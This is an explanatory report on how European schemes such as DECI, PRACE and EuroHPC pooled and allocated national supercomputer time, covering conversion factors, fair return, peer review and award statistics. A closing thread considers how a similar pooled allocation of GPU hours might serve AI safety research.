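# How PRACE and EuroHPC pooled national supercomputer time, and what they suggest for AI safety research

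## What it means to share a supercomputer across borders

A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of servers, called nodes, and a network fast enough to let them all work on one calculation. Scientists use these machines to simulate climates, materials and proteins, and increasingly to train AI models. Supercomputers cost a lot to buy and run, and they become outdated within a few years. Different designs suit different problems, and few countries can afford one of every kind.

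Since 2005, European states have dealt with this partly by letting each other's researchers compete for time on their supercomputers. The host, meaning the state whose centre houses and runs the machine, gives a foreign researcher an account and a budget of hours. The researcher logs in remotely, uploads a program and its data, waits in the same queue as other users, and downloads the results.

A pool like this grants time on separate machines and does not join them into one, so no calculation can be larger than its biggest machine can run. EuroHPC JU, the European Union's joint undertaking for supercomputing, once listed its awards by centre: 765 million core hours in Finland, 383 million in Slovenia, 151 million in Bulgaria, 141 million in the Czech Republic and 121 million in Luxembourg. The total is 1.56 billion, but a program running in Finland cannot use idle processors in Slovenia.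 Barth's *DECI (Tier-1) Access* lists the Swedish winners in one round of DECI, the oldest of the European exchanges. One project went to a machine in Ostrava, one to a machine in Finland and two to a machine in Edinburgh.

### How centres measure and grant time

Each unit measures one piece of hardware in use for one hour. A core is the part of a processor that carries out one stream of instructions, and a core hour is one core for one hour. A node hour is one whole server for one hour. A GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most large AI models. The conversion between units depends on the machine. At LCRC, the computing centre of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, a node hour equals 128 core hours on the machine Improv but 36 on Bebop, because their nodes have different numbers of cores. On Swing, LCRC counts one node hour as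 eight GPU hours.

NERSC, a large US research computing centre, publishes the formula by which it charges a job:

charge = hours × number of nodes × priority factor × machine factor

A job that takes 100 ordinary nodes for five hours at normal priority is charged 5 × 100 × 1 × 1 = 500 node hours. The charge is based on the nodes the job reserves, so a job that holds all 100 but computes on only one is still charged 500.

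Researchers usually get computing time by writing a proposal. Staff at the computing centre check that the program can run well on the machine (the technical assessment), and a panel of scientists ranks the proposals. The winners receive a set number of hours on a named machine, which they must use before an expiry date. In the call for its standard awards, EuroHPC JU (2025) granted time for one year and promised access within four months of the closing date.

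Allocations have an expiry date because computing time can't be stored. A machine of 1,000 nodes can yield at most 8.76 million node hours in a year, and hours left idle on Tuesday can't be used on Wednesday. DKRZ's *Can I get my compute time back?* explains this to researchers at the German Climate Computing Centre who have lost time to a bug, a broken node or a late start. The centre estimates what its machine can deliver in a year, allowing for downtime and gaps between jobs of different sizes, and its scientific steering committee allocates all of it. "We have no secret stash of nodes we could fire up," the centre tells them. Most of the forgone hours still get used, because another project's job runs instead, but the researcher who was entitled to them can't get them back.

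For this reason, funders push projects to use their hours steadily. *Allocation Reduction Information*, from the US Department of Energy's computing research office (ASCR), sets out a rule for 2026 under which a project loses a quarter of its remaining hours if it has used less than 10 per cent of its allocation by 1 November.

An international pool has the same problem. A host loses little by lending hours that its own researchers would have left idle, but hours it reserves for foreign projects may go to waste if those projects start slowly, as they normally seem to do. Fagerholm and Kennedy, two managers of DECI, observed in their progress report *Second Annual Report of WP2* (2013) that DECI projects used little time in their first months and progressively more towards the end.

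### Why one hour is not worth another

Machines differ in chip speed, memory and how fast their nodes exchange data. A core hour on a machine without GPUs is very useful to a chemist but nearly useless for training a language model. The differences are large even within one centre. In 2008 NERSC applied a charge factor of 6.5 to its machine Franklin and 3.6 to Jacquard, so 1,000 hours on Franklin used as much of a project's allocation as about 1,800 on Jacquard. Under NERSC's current rules, a machine's factor reflects scarcity as well as performance, so it can't be read as a measure of performance alone.

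States that trade hours therefore need an exchange rate. DECI measured time in "standard hours", each equal to one hour on one core of a 1.7 GHz IBM Power4+ processor, and gave every other machine a conversion factor. In principle, Fagerholm and Kennedy explain, staff should have timed a set of test programs on each new machine and on the Power4+ and averaged the speed-ups. The staff never did this systematically. It would have taken a lot of work, and once the old processors were gone, nobody could time newer programs on them. The average would also have been a poor guide to any particular program. Instead, a small informal panel that included people from the host's centre agreed on a factor for each machine. The panel considered a factor good if the host was content with what it got back and the scientists with the work they got done.

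Fagerholm and Kennedy report that this satisfied everyone. They ran the scheme, so their account should be discounted somewhat, but the amounts at stake were small, and it is believable that nobody thought precision was worth arguing over. People might have felt differently if more had been at stake.

To compare how much computing time each country won, PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, weighted core hours by each machine's result on Linpack, a standard test that times the solution of a large system of linear equations. PRACE was dissatisfied with this method because Linpack does not represent how real scientific programs perform, and because overclocking and accelerator chips distort the scores. Its council appointed a working group to devise a replacement. EuroHPC JU's 2025 call lists the node hours on offer for each machine without converting them to a common unit.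 This is enough for a researcher choosing where to apply, but not for judging whether two countries have contributed equally.

### Why a state shares, and what it gives up

European planners sort machines into tiers. Fagerholm and Kennedy define Tier-0 as the largest European systems, those that PRACE's hosts offered to the whole continent, and Tier-1 as national machines (or machines for one field of science). Tier-2 covers regional and campus machines. CORDIS's *Support to the next implementation phase of Pan-European High Performance Computing infrastructure*, a European Commission call for proposals, also requires Tier-0 machines to devote "a significant fraction of cycles" to pan-European use and to meet a minimum performance that the partners reset from time to time. Under this definition, a very large machine reserved entirely for national use is not Tier-0, and a machine that qualifies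 today may no longer qualify in a few years.

One reason for countries to share supercomputers is to use designs they don't own. *An Administrative Framework for Tier-1 Resource Exchange within Europe*, by Karagiannopoulos, Liabotis and Rijks, says the Distributed European Computer Initiative (DECI) aimed to give each country roughly as much computing as it contributed, but on different classes of machine. According to CSC, the Finnish national centre, about 60 per cent of the time offered in the 2016 round was on Cray supercomputers and the rest was on Intel clusters, some of them with accelerator chips. A country that owned only one of these types could trade for time on the other. When Slovakia joined a later round, three of its projects went to machines in Ireland, Poland and Italy, according to the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Slovakia has joined the call of the Distributed European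 Computer Initiative*.

Trading small amounts of time on mid-sized machines doesn't help a researcher whose calculation is too big for any of them. In one DECI round, two applicants, one Dutch and one Swiss, asked for about ten times as much time as the average project, and the reviewers advised them to apply for Tier-0 time. Access to a Tier-0 machine is the main attraction of a pool for a country that doesn't have one. The University of Innsbruck, in Austria, recommends PRACE to its researchers for work that needs many thousands of cores and many millions of hours, which it considers beyond the scale of national installations.

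Sharing can also help at peak demand, since one country may be busy when another is not, but the evidence for this is weaker. In DECI's early rounds, every partner had more good proposals than it had computing time for, so none had spare hours to lend. Leftover hours appeared only later, when new partners joined with machines but few strong proposals and when rounds became more frequent.

States also hope for scientific standing. The Commission's call mentions keeping Europe at the forefront of scientific breakthroughs, and PRACE cites European competitiveness. These are stated aims, not findings, but a finance ministry may well care more about them than about computer architectures.

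But the host also gives up time that its own researchers applied for or might have applied for. PRACE reports that applicants across its competitions asked on average for twice the time available, and that 62 per cent of the time went to projects whose leader worked in a different country from the machine. That figure overstates what the hosts gave away on balance, because it counts a German researcher using a Swiss machine and a Swiss researcher using a German one as two foreign projects.

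The host also pays for the electricity, no matter whose job is running, and its staff answer the foreign users' questions. Staff can run short before machines do, and DECI's managers turned down a plan for short trial allocations partly because they had too few people to help newcomers adapt their programs. Reviewing proposals also takes labour. In one round, a newly formed panel had to write 68 reviews of 34 proposals, and some reviews arrived too late for the projects to start on time.

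Little of this reaches a pool as cash. The host instead provides machine time, staff or services, which is called an in-kind contribution. Such contributions are easy to promise because the machine is already there, but they are hard to compare, for the same reasons that the standard hour is only a rough measure.

### Computing for AI safety research

AI safety research, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, needs computing to evaluate models, study their internals and run training experiments. Evaluators run a model through large sets of tasks to see what it can and will do, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the bigger tests are becoming too expensive to build. Researchers who study internals record or alter the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs, so they need a copy of the model on hardware they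 can control. Training experiments can need far more computing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained mid-sized language models on text that portrayed AI in different ways, to see whether the portrayal changed the models' behaviour. Each run used about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 GPU, or a little over three days on 256 of them. Industry holds much of the most advanced AI computing capacity, as *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) points out. Inside a company, safety research competes for chips with customers and with the development of stronger models, and Gan (2026) models this competition in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Outside industry, CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes a free service of 256 older A100 GPUs for safety researchers, but that is one owner's machine. A pooled allocation would be a stated number of GPU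 hours that the owners of machines in several countries set aside for AI safety research, open to applicants from all the participating countries under common rules. It would not give outside testers access to companies' unreleased models, which still requires the developer's agreement.

### Who pays, who chooses, what the host keeps

The members of every pool have to settle who pays for the machines and their running costs, who chooses the projects, and how much time the host keeps for itself. Dividing the time can mean splitting one machine's hours into separate shares, each awarded by different judges. IT4Innovations' *For users*, from the Czech national centre, says Czech researchers can apply for time on LUMI, a machine in Finland, through either the centre's own competition or EuroHPC's.

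A state that contributes a lot of computer time will want some assurance that it is not simply subsidising other countries' researchers. The usual assurance is fair return (*juste retour* in the European documents), the rule that a country's researchers get back roughly what the country put in. A country that puts in ten million standard hours can then expect its projects to receive something near ten million, less a small share for outsiders. This makes it safe to join, but it can prevent judges from choosing purely on merit. If the best proposals in a given year come mostly from two countries, judges who follow the rule will have to pass over some of them for weaker ones. Fair return also leaves little time for countries that have no machine to offer, whose researchers have the most to gain.

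European states have shared supercomputers in three ways. In DECI, from 2005, national centres exchanged around 5 per cent of their machine time each year. Each country usually ranked its own researchers' proposals and got back most of the time it contributed (at least 70 per cent by 2016). In PRACE, from 2010, a few hosts provided the largest machines and gave part of their time to a single competition, in which scientists judged proposals on merit wherever in Europe the applicant worked. EuroHPC, founded in 2018, buys machines with joint money and divides the time according to who paid. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, it has allocated between 35 and 50 per cent of each machine's capacity across Europe since April 2021.

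## Bartering national machine time: DEISA and DECI from 2005

The European exchange of computing time grew out of DEISA, the Distributed European Infrastructure for Supercomputing Applications. This project, which the EU funded until 2011, connected national centres' supercomputers through a dedicated high-speed network. In 2005 its members launched DECI, which at first stood for DEISA Extreme Computing Initiative, and began calling for proposals every spring.

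CORDIS's *45 projects allowed computing time on European supercomputing network DEISA*, a news item from November 2007, gives results for the first three rounds. In 2005 and 2006 scientists submitted 40 to 50 proposals a year, and more than 50 projects got time over the two years. In 2007 they submitted over 60, and DEISA gave 45 of them a total of 30 million hours, an average of about 670,000 each. The scientists on these 45 projects came from 14 European countries. Seven of those countries, including Poland, Portugal and Ukraine, had no DEISA centre, so the exchange served outsiders from early on. One German-British project simulated proteins that bind to a cell membrane and bend it. In the simulations, the bends pulled the proteins towards each other, an effect physicists had been investigating for two decades.

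DEISA held six rounds of DECI, one a year. In September 2011 DECI moved to PRACE, which had started its own competition for time on Europe's largest machines the year before. PRACE ran DECI through a series of EU-funded projects and renamed it the Distributed European Computing Initiative. At first it held two rounds a year. According to Karagiannopoulos and colleagues, the aim was to keep up the momentum until a more permanent programme was ready.

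The table covers the rounds with the fullest figures. Fagerholm and Kennedy report on DECI-7 to DECI-10, and *Periodic Report on Results from Projects Supported by Applications Enabling and Porting* (Hautreux, Johnson and Lührs, 2020) covers DECI-15 and DECI-16. From DECI-7 on, the hours are standard hours, the common unit based on an old IBM processor.

| Round | Access from | Proposals | Projects awarded | Hours offered (millions) | Hours awarded (millions) |
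|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | over 60 | 45 | – | 30 |
| DECI-7 | 2011 | 54 | 35 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| DECI-8 | 2012 | 49 | 33 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| DECI-9 | 2012 | 45 | 31 | 138.2 | 103.5 |
| DECI-10 | 2013 | 85 | 37 | 173.8 | 158.0 |
| DECI-15 | 2019 | 73 | 40 | – | 497.9 |
| DECI-16 | 2020 | 68 | 48 | – | 559.6 |

The sixfold growth in hours after 2011 is partly due to the unit, because one hour on a newer core counts as several standard hours. Barth reports that Swedish projects won 82.3 million standard hours in DECI-13, equal to 20.6 million hours on the Swedish machine Beskow, so each Beskow hour counted as about four standard hours. CSC's *What is DECI?* puts the total supply for DECI-14, in 2016, at about 110 million actual core hours.

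DECI time was harder to get than the number of winners suggests. Two thirds of the DECI-9 proposals succeeded, but applicants had asked for 304 million standard hours and got about 104 million. In DECI-10 they asked for 535 million and got 158 million. Some winners received far less than they requested. The only applied mathematics project in DECI-9, for example, asked for 25.2 million hours and received 5 million.

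### How a round worked

Before each round, a country that wanted to take part named a machine and the percentage of that machine's time it would offer. DECI's staff multiplied the hours by the machine's conversion factor to get standard hours. They converted applicants' requests with the same factors, so they could compare supply with demand. In April 2013 they made the informal panel that set these factors an official part of the procedure and began recording its reasoning for use in setting later factors.

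A "home site", normally the computing centre in the applicant's country, then checked each proposal's paperwork and assessed it technically. If the applicant's country had contributed nothing, a centre in another country did this instead. The centre in Oslo, for example, was the home site for a French project in DECI-15.

National panels did most of the scientific evaluation. Each contributing country's panel ranked that country's own proposals, using a form that covered the proposal's quality and likely impact, the applicant's ability, the hours requested and the project's fit with the call. Other reviewers judged proposals from countries that were not contributors, were new to DECI or had submitted too few for a meaningful ranking. For these, DECI borrowed a panel from HPC-Europa, another EU project, until that project finished at the end of 2012. PRACE then recruited 33 reviewers from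 13 countries within a couple of months. By 2020 DECI was using the reviewers from PRACE's competition for the largest machines.

National panels are fairly reliable judges when dividing their own country's share, because favouring a weak project takes hours from their compatriots, but they are less reliable when the hours come from a shared pool. DECI-9 admitted two industrial projects after national committees reviewed them. Because some countries restrict non-academic use of their machines, both projects received hours meant for outsiders. Fagerholm and Kennedy recommended that the international panel judge such projects in future, since a national panel might overrate companies from its own country.

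The DECI Access and Allocations Committee, a joint committee of the contributing centres, made the awards by videoconference. Each country's members first recommended as many of their own projects as their contribution would cover. The committee confirmed these, chose the outside projects, and shared out any remaining hours. Staff then matched projects to machines according to what each program needed.

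The matching was never exact. In DECI-10 the British machines took on 50.4 million standard hours of work, although the UK had offered 41 million, while Italy's machines were assigned only 0.5 million of the 6.4 million Italy had offered. Centres that went over their commitment agreed to do so and earned no credit for it. Of the 37 projects in that round, 32 ran outside the applicant's country. But according to CSC's call text, individual centres may restrict who can use their machines, for instance because of US export rules.

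### The 70 per cent guarantee

By 2016 the calls promised that projects from each contributing country would together receive at least 70 per cent of the machine time that country had put in. Up to 30 per cent could go to projects from countries that contributed nothing to the round.

In an invented example with three countries, A offers 8 million hours on a machine 1.25 times as fast as the reference processor, which counts as 8 × 1.25 = 10 million standard hours. After conversion, B's offer comes to 6 million and C's to 4 million, so the pool holds 20 million. The guarantee gives A's researchers 7 million hours, B's 4.2 million and C's 2.8 million, a total of 14 million. The remaining 6 million go to outsiders.

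Now suppose outsiders have good projects for only 3 million hours and C's researchers for only 1 million. The committee has 4.8 million hours left over. If A has the best remaining proposals, its researchers can end up with 11.8 million hours, more than A put in. C gets no credit for the 1.8 million hours it was entitled to but didn't use.

The conversion factor also affects how much time each country and project gets. If the panel had rated A's machine at 1.5, A's offer would count as 12 million standard hours and its guarantee would rise to 8.4 million, although A offered no more machine time. A foreign project awarded 3 million standard hours on that machine would get 2 million actual hours instead of 2.4 million.

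Outsiders generally received much less than the 30 per cent maximum. In both 2013 and 2020, DECI's managers put the outside share at 15 per cent. The project lists from DECI-9 and DECI-10 give a combined outside share of about 14 per cent of the hours offered, including the two industrial projects. In DECI-16 the share was between 16 and 22 per cent of the hours awarded, depending on whether Cyprus is counted as an outsider. Cyprus administered its own projects but is not among the fifteen contributors named in SeRC's *DECI16 call for proposals is open*.

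### What countries got back

Fagerholm and Kennedy list each DECI-10 project with its home site and award, and separately list what each country offered. Comparing the two lists shows how closely the awards followed fair return. The figures exclude the outside projects and are in millions of standard hours.

| Country | Offered | Awarded to projects with a home site there | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
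| UK | 41.0 | 38.3 | 93% |
| Poland | 26.4 | 5.5 | 21% |
| Sweden | 15.9 | 26.2 | 165% |
| Netherlands | 15.7 | 5.8 | 37% |
| Germany | 14.7 | 17.1 | 116% |
| Finland | 14.4 | 15.9 | 111% |
| Norway | 12.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Switzerland | 11.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Czech Republic | 8.0 | 7.2 | 90% |
| Italy | 6.4 | 8.5 | 133% |
| Ireland | 4.5 | 6.5 | 145% |
| Turkey | 3.2 | 2.5 | 79% |

Four of the twelve countries got back less than the 70 per cent that DECI later promised, mainly because they had few projects to put forward. Fair return entitled a country to a share of the pooled time, but the country needed good projects to use it. Norway submitted no proposals. Switzerland submitted one, which the reviewers thought belonged on a Tier-0 machine. Poland offered more time than any country except the UK but submitted only one proposal, which was accepted.

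The same thing seems to have happened later, in DECI-16. SeRC names Finland and Spain among the contributors, but none of the 48 winning projects are from either country. Unless they withdrew after the call opened, both gave time and got none back in that round.

This could have caused disputes about unfair distribution, but as of 2013 Fagerholm and Kennedy knew of none. Some centres even let projects overrun their allocations if the scientists had a good reason. The small stakes surely helped, as they had with the conversion factors.

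The success rates also support the worry that fair return interferes with choosing on merit. In DECI-10, all three Irish proposals won, as did five of seven Swedish and seven of fourteen British proposals. Only two of twelve Italian proposals did, even though Italy got back more than it had put in. Italy's contribution was so small relative to its number of proposals that most were bound to lose. Nobody can tell whether the rejected Italian projects were better than the Irish winners, because separate national panels ranked them and no one compared the rankings.

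### Joining and leaving round by round

Under PRACE, unlike under DEISA, partners could choose in each round whether to contribute. Spain contributed to every other round, and two French centres, CINES and IDRIS, dropped out. The contributors kept changing in later years. CINECA's *DECI-13 opens on 14 August 2015* lists fifteen countries, and CINECA's *Call for Proposals for HPC Compute Resources from DECI-14* lists thirteen, with Germany and Serbia no longer included.

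A country that contributed no machine time to a round lost its guarantee, but its researchers could still apply as outsiders. Spain contributed 2.4 million hours to DECI-9, and two of its five proposals won. It contributed nothing to DECI-10 and still got two projects, though from eleven proposals.

The outside share was also open both to countries that had no machine to offer and to countries that chose not to offer one. CSC's *Call for Proposals for HPC Compute Resources from DECI-16* lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland as the providers of PRACE's largest machines. France, Germany and Switzerland did not contribute to DECI-16, yet a Swiss project won 28 million standard hours in that round, the fourth-largest award. The rules allowed this, but it is hard to see the award as help for a country short of computers.

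Changing membership also made fair return hard to check. Karagiannopoulos and colleagues describe how centres declared their contributions before each DECI round and a coordinator collected them in a spreadsheet. Early declarations were unreliable, since a country might promise time on a machine it was still buying. Staff then copied the commitments by hand into the project management database. The information was not all in one place, so anyone comparing what a country had given and received over several rounds had to piece it together.

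The surviving figures suggest this was a real problem. Karagiannopoulos and two colleagues count 12 contributing countries in DECI-9 and 16 in DECI-10, while Fagerholm and Kennedy count 14 and 12 respectively. All three also contributed to Fagerholm and Kennedy's document, so even the people closest to DECI did not have one agreed list.

The share of offered hours that the committee awarded also fell, from about 99 per cent in DECI-7 and DECI-8 to 75 per cent in DECI-9 and 91 per cent in DECI-10, even though applicants had asked for far more than the total supply. The new partners' lack of proposals and the more frequent rounds contributed to the unused hours, so opting in and out was not the only cause.

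Karagiannopoulos and colleagues proposed a timetable of twelve milestones and a shared web database. Countries would first say whether they planned to take part and roughly how much they would contribute, so that the managers could judge whether the round was feasible. A month before the call opened, each centre would enter full details of its machine, its conversion factor and the hours committed. These figures would be updated a final time during the evaluation, before projects were assigned to machines. Once projects were running, staff would record the hours used on each machine and could compare promised, committed and used hours over one, two or three years.

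This would have shown in a report which countries kept giving less than they took, but those countries would have faced no penalty. A running account of debts and credits was the obvious next step, but Fagerholm and Kennedy advised against it. Centres with many good proposals would quickly owe more machine time than they could return in later rounds, and letting them return something else, such as data storage, would require another exchange rate. They thought this was a lot of bureaucracy for a problem nobody had complained about, which was reasonable on the evidence they had in 2013. The managers were still using the old project database in 2020, when Hautreux and colleagues called it outdated and difficult to maintain.

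### The last round

DECI-17 appears to have been the last round. It offered twelve months of access from June 2021 (PDC, *Applications for DECI-17 call closing on 31 January!*, 2021), and nine Swedish applications won time (Axner, *Great Success of Swedish Researchers in the PRACE DECI17 HPC Systems Access*). PDC's retrospective, *PRACE Change of Pace*, mentions the DECI calls in the past tense, but PRACE does not seem to have announced or explained their end.

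DECI's lack of a permanent organisation is a more likely reason than lack of demand, since in 2020 it was still getting about seventy proposals a year and the amount of time it awarded had grown. Countries bartered machine time but not the staff who ran the rounds and helped users, and much of that work depended on EU grants that lasted a few years each. When PRACE ran DECI as an "Optional Programme", which its members could choose whether to join, there was no staff time for adapting users' programs, so DECI-15 turned away any project that needed such help. Years earlier, PRACE had decided not to offer multi-year access to whole scientific communities, partly because it feared a gap between phases of its operations.

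The timing suggests that EuroHPC also gave the national centres less reason to keep an exchange going. EuroHPC began to allocate time on its own new machines across Europe in April 2021, after DECI-17 had closed to applications but before the DECI-17 projects started. A researcher who wanted a type of machine that was missing at home now had another place to apply.

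## Hosts give time to a common competition: PRACE's peer review from 2010

In PRACE's competition for time on Europe's largest machines, one committee put proposals from all over Europe on a single list. The competition did not use DECI's national panels or its fair-return rule.

The plan began as a British initiative in 2004, according to *UK Participation in HPC at the European Level* (2012), a report by the e-Infrastructure Leadership Council, an advisory body to the British government. The planners wanted Europe to have a few machines that no single state could reasonably afford, and to award time on them according to the quality of scientists' proposals. *D2.4.1 Initial Report on the Peer Review Process* (Wright and Dias, 2008) set out principles for judging those proposals. On 23 April 2010, 21 members founded PRACE as a non-profit association under Belgian law, with offices in Brussels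 (PRACE's *Frequently Asked Questions*).

Each country could have only one member. Under the rules in PRACE's *Members*, this had to be the organisation in charge of the country's supercomputing services. It needed a letter from a ministry confirming that role and the unanimous approval of the existing members. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were the first hosts, and Switzerland became the fifth in 2016. The other members were General Partners, which offered no Tier-0 machine. The hosts had paid for their own machines, which remained national, and the e-Infrastructure Leadership Council complained that this had "diluted" the original plan and let Germany and France dominate.

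PRACE told applicants that it judged them on scientific excellence alone. The *Guide for Applicants to Tier-0 Resources* (2012) adds the principle of "no parallel assessment", meaning that all member countries accepted one central review. This central review also made proposals from different countries comparable, which DECI's separate rankings had not done.

### From proposal to award

In 2019, a chemist in Lisbon could have applied to PRACE for 40 million core hours on MareNostrum, a Spanish supercomputer in Barcelona. PRACE held two calls a year, in spring and autumn, each open for about eight weeks. The chemist would have needed a research job and a civilian topic, and she could not have submitted a proposal that had already won time from another programme.

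PRACE's staff first checked the paperwork, which took about a week. Giuffreda and Marsella (2019), who both worked at CSCS, the Swiss host centre, warned applicants in *PRACE Project Access* that a missing CV, the wrong template or too many pages meant rejection. They also described the later stages of the review in detail.

The hosts' specialists then carried out the technical assessment in about two weeks. They asked whether the project needed a Tier-0 machine at all, whether its software ran efficiently on the machine the applicant had chosen, and whether that machine suited the work. They could suggest more hours, fewer hours or a different machine. They rated the project "strongly recommended", "recommended" or "proposed for rejection". By 2016, a technical rejection ended the application, according to *Overview of the PRACE Peer Review Process* (Tavares, Pineda and Kennedy, 2016).

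Three outside scientists then reviewed the proposal and the technical report. They assessed the proposal's originality and methods, the plan for running the project and publishing the results, and the record of the chemist and her team. The chemist could suggest reviewers, but PRACE would use at most one of them, and she never learned who reviewed her proposal. By 2018, PRACE drew on more than 600 experts.

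The applicant then received the anonymous reports and could correct errors or supply missing information. This right to reply matters more in computing than it might in other fields, because a reviewer who misreads one timing table can wrongly conclude that a program wastes half the machine's capacity.

The Access Committee, a group of senior scientists, ranked the proposals. In 2012 it divided them by field among small panels of experts and merged the panels' lists. By 2019 it had adopted a procedure modelled on that of the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research. Two committee members, called rapporteurs, took charge of each proposal. They chose its reviewers, settled disagreements between the reviews and agreed on a grade. The committee dropped proposals below a threshold unless a member asked to discuss them. It discussed the rest in full session, where one rapporteur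 presented each proposal, technical experts commented on its feasibility, and the other rapporteur could argue for a different grade. If the first rapporteur and the chair couldn't agree on a score, the committee voted. It also went back over similar proposals to check that it had graded them consistently.

A separate session then fitted the ranking to the hours available, and the Board of Directors confirmed the result. In principle PRACE worked down the list until it ran out of hours or good proposals, but each machine had its own supply of hours. For the 16th call, insideHPC (2017) reported, Germany offered 70 million core hours on its machine Hazel Hen and required applicants to ask for at least 35 million, so at most two projects could fit. If the best proposal for Hazel Hen had asked for 40 million, the remaining 30 million would have been less than the minimum request. PRACE would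 then have had to trim a request, move a project to another machine or leave the hours unawarded. Whether a project received hours could therefore depend on the machine as well as the ranking.

According to Giuffreda and Marsella, the session also took account of "administrative constraints and agreements of PRACE partners", so factors other than merit could enter the decision after the scientists had finished their review.

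The process took about five months from deadline to access. CINECA's *7th PRACE Project Access (Tier-0) Call Open* gives a deadline of 26 March 2013, a week for applicants' replies from 31 May, decisions in the second week of July and access from 3 September. In 2018 the deadline was 2 May and winners could start on 2 October, but PRACE planned to announce the results only at the end of September (PDC's *PRACE 17th Call for Proposals for Project Access now open* (2018)). That schedule gave winners a few days' notice before their hours began to expire. The EuroHPC JU kept much the same steps for its largest awards and allows six months for them.

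Projects could run for one, two or three years, but PRACE committed hours for only one year at a time, so the second and third years were provisional. Access was free, but winners had to publish their results and send a final report within two months of finishing. A group that failed to report could lose the right to apply again, and PRACE could charge its institution for the computing time. Winners couldn't get more hours later, and PRACE extended a project's deadline only if technical problems at the centre had kept them off the machine. DECI's centres were more lenient about overruns.

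A rejected applicant could ask PRACE's staff for an explanation and then appeal to the Board of Directors about the procedure, but not about the award decision, which was final.

### Preparatory Access

The hardest part of the application for a newcomer was probably showing that the program could use thousands of cores efficiently. Suppose a simulation takes 100 hours on 1,000 cores. On 2,000 cores it should ideally take 50, but it takes 60 because the cores spend time exchanging data. It now uses 120,000 core hours instead of 100,000 and runs at 83 per cent of its ideal speed. Efficiency usually drops further as the number of cores grows, until adding more is pointless.

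Applicants had to supply a table of such timings. Giuffreda and Marsella told them to time the program on the machine they wanted, or on one of comparable size with the same architecture, network and software. PRACE did not accept estimates from related programs. Someone who had only used a small university cluster couldn't meet this requirement without first getting access to a large machine.

Preparatory Access came in four types and gave researchers a small amount of Tier-0 time to test and improve their programs.

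| Type | Purpose | Help from PRACE's experts | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measure how a program performs on a Tier-0 machine | No | 2 months |
| B | Adapt and improve the program | No | 6 months |
| C | Adapt and improve the program | Yes | 6 months |
| D | Adapt the program on a national machine first, then on a Tier-0 machine | Yes | – |

PRACE offered types A to C by 2012 and had added type D by 2018 (Bogaerts, *PRACE in a Nutshell*). Type D suited people whose programs were least ready, because they could do the early work on a smaller machine.

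These applications needed only a technical review. In 2019 researchers could apply for types A and B at any time and start within two weeks. PRACE assessed types C and D in quarterly batches because it had a limited number of experts to lend. Tavares and colleagues explain that if the hours ran short, PRACE served suitable applicants in order of arrival rather than by scientific merit. Researchers weren't allowed to use these hours for their actual research.

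The University of Innsbruck told its researchers that Preparatory Access was advisable but not compulsory if they had already shown that their program scaled. That exemption favoured groups that had already used a large machine. Researchers in host countries may have had access to one through the national share, while those in Cyprus or Portugal would more often have had to spend months on a preparatory project first.

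### How many won, and how much

By October 2017, after the 15th call, PRACE had supported 570 projects with nearly 16 billion core hours. A year later, Bogaerts counted 652 projects and over 19 billion. Segers (2021), in *Impact in the Digital Domain*, gives 873 projects and over 30 billion.

The table below shows how the odds changed. It combines PRACE's announcements for the 4th and 24th calls with trade press reports from HPCwire for the 8th call, HPCwire (2017) for the 14th and insideHPC for the 15th. The counts for the 5th and 21st calls come from two Scientific Computing World articles, *PRACE awards record number of core hours* and *PRACE awards 2.45 billion core hours for research proposals*.

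| Call | Year | Proposals | Projects awarded | Success rate | Core hours awarded (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 2012 | 78 | 43 | 55% | 1,134 |
| 5th | 2012 | 80 | 57 | 71% | – |
| 8th | 2014 | 124 | 44 | 35% | – |
| 14th | 2017 | 113 | 59 | 52% | nearly 2,000 |
| 15th | 2017 | – | 46 | – | nearly 1,700 |
| 21st | 2020 | 63 | 51 | 81% | 2,450 |
| 24th | 2022 | 62 | 31 | 50% | 2,136 |

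An applicant to the 21st call was more than twice as likely to win as one to the 8th. The supply of hours and the number of applicants both changed a lot between those calls, so the higher success rate isn't evidence of a change in the quality of the science. PRACE's *Impact of HPC Statistics & KPIs* describes a low point between the 10th and 13th calls, when the hosts' first commitments were running out and requests reached five times the supply. A second phase, PRACE 2, began with the 14th call and provided about 2 billion core hours per call, rising to 2.5 billion from the 19th.

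PRACE couldn't award all of the additional hours at first, although applicants were still asking for more than it had. Some of the new hours were on machines with unfamiliar designs, and many researchers' programs weren't ready for them. The gap between the hours available and the hours awarded closed only after the 21st call. DECI had the same problem earlier, under fair return.

PRACE, however, seems to have given fewer projects roughly what they wanted, while DECI spread its time more thinly. Applicants to PRACE's 4th call asked for 1,927 million core hours, an average of about 25 million each, and the winners received about 26 million each. In DECI-10 the average request was 6.3 million standard hours and the average award was only 4.3 million. These averages don't prove the difference, since PRACE may have favoured large requests and then cut them. But its stated policy was to try to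 give each successful project the full amount it requested, though it warned in its guide that the amount could change.

The average award also grew, from about 34 million core hours in the 14th call to 48 million in the 21st and 69 million in the 24th, though the amount of work done in a core hour differs between older and newer machines. In the second phase PRACE raised both the minimum project size and the quality threshold. The minimum request in the 16th call was 15 million core hours on MareNostrum and 68 million on Piz Daint, the Swiss machine.

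Proposals became fewer and apparently weaker in the 15th call, and PRACE called this a sign of its new policy's success. That is hard to accept on the numbers alone, because applications would also have fallen if capable groups with medium-sized problems had given up.

### Was merit review neutral between countries?

PRACE claimed that the country of a project leader's institution did not affect the chance of winning computer time. As evidence, it said that the share of projects running outside the leader's country had stayed fairly stable.

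But that share can't show neutrality. If project leaders came only from the five host countries, in equal numbers, and PRACE assigned machines at random, four projects in five would still run abroad, even though no one from a General Partner had won any time. In the 15th call, the two largest awards went to groups in Madrid (122.4 million core hours) and Dresden (109 million), both on Piz Daint in Switzerland. Both counted as foreign projects, although their leaders worked in host countries.

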